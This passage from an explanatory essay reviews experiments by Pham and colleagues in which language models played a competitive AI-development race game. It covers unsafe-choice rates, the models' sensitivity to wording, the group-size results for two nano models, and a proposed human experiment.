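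A single sentence in the instructions changed the models' behaviour more than the payoffs usually did. In it, Pham and colleagues described the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks, on a six-step scale. From the lowest step to the highest, the share of unsafe choices rose by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The models' unsafe rates in the race are therefore a poor guide to how they would act with other instructions. Among people, the measured attitude to risk had almost no connection with unsafe play.

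It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that is not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent. When the researchers replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q, its choices depended on which letter stood for which action. Larger models may do much better, but they were not given the same detailed test, so their unsafe moves could reflect either a strategy or an arithmetic mistake.

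### Races with three to five companies

In the study by Pham and colleagues, only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano played in larger groups. They took part in 180 races with three, four or five companies, ten for each combination of model, group size and risk. The table gives the share of unsafe choices.

| Model | Maximum risk | Three companies | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 10% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
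| GPT-5-nano | 60% | 18% | 30% | 21% |
| GPT-5-nano | 90% | 13% | 29% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 10% | 84% | 88% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 60% | 84% | 89% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 90% | 82% | 84% | 85% |

At a maximum risk of 90 per cent, as calculated earlier, the sum rule selects safe development among three companies and unsafe development among four or five. At 10 and 60 per cent, it selects unsafe development for all three group sizes, so group size should not change which strategy prevails.

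At 90 per cent, GPT-5-nano's unsafe rate rose from 13 per cent with three companies to 29 per cent with four, which is the direction the rule predicts. But the rate also rose from three to four companies at 60 per cent, where the rule predicts no change, and at both levels it fell again with five. GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe more than 80 per cent of the time whatever the number of companies. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance, because each figure comes from only ten races and decisions in the same race depend on one another.

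Pham and colleagues don't claim to have measured the effect of group size. Their study has no matching races with two companies, and adding a company also changes the payoffs in each round and lengthens the instructions. The theory covers the change in payoffs but not the longer instructions, which could affect the results because these language models are sensitive to wording.

The same races allow a limited comparison with the human results on falling behind. When the instructions didn't describe the executive, GPT-5-nano developed unsafely in 20 per cent of rounds when it was leading or tied for the lead, and in 33 per cent when it was last. When they described a risk-seeking executive, the order reversed, to 63 per cent for leaders and 50 per cent for those in last place. Pham and colleagues suggest that this may be because companies that often develop unsafely are more likely to take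 the lead. The same problem affects any comparison of leaders and followers whose positions aren't assigned at random.

A direct test of the predicted effect of competition would have people play the race in groups of two, three, four and five, at a maximum risk of 90 per cent, to see whether development becomes unsafe when the group grows from three to four. To test selection as well, the experiment would need to have participants play many races with changing rivals and show them what others had earned, so that they could copy successful strategies. It would have to exclude conditional strategies at first, because they change the prediction even for two players.

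The number of participants would also affect the results. In the earlier five-player example, a takeover by cooperators needed about a hundred times as many attempts in a population of 100 as in one of 20. Experimenters might observe a few such takeovers among 20 people over a long series of races. With 100 people, the results would mostly reflect the strategies participants started with.
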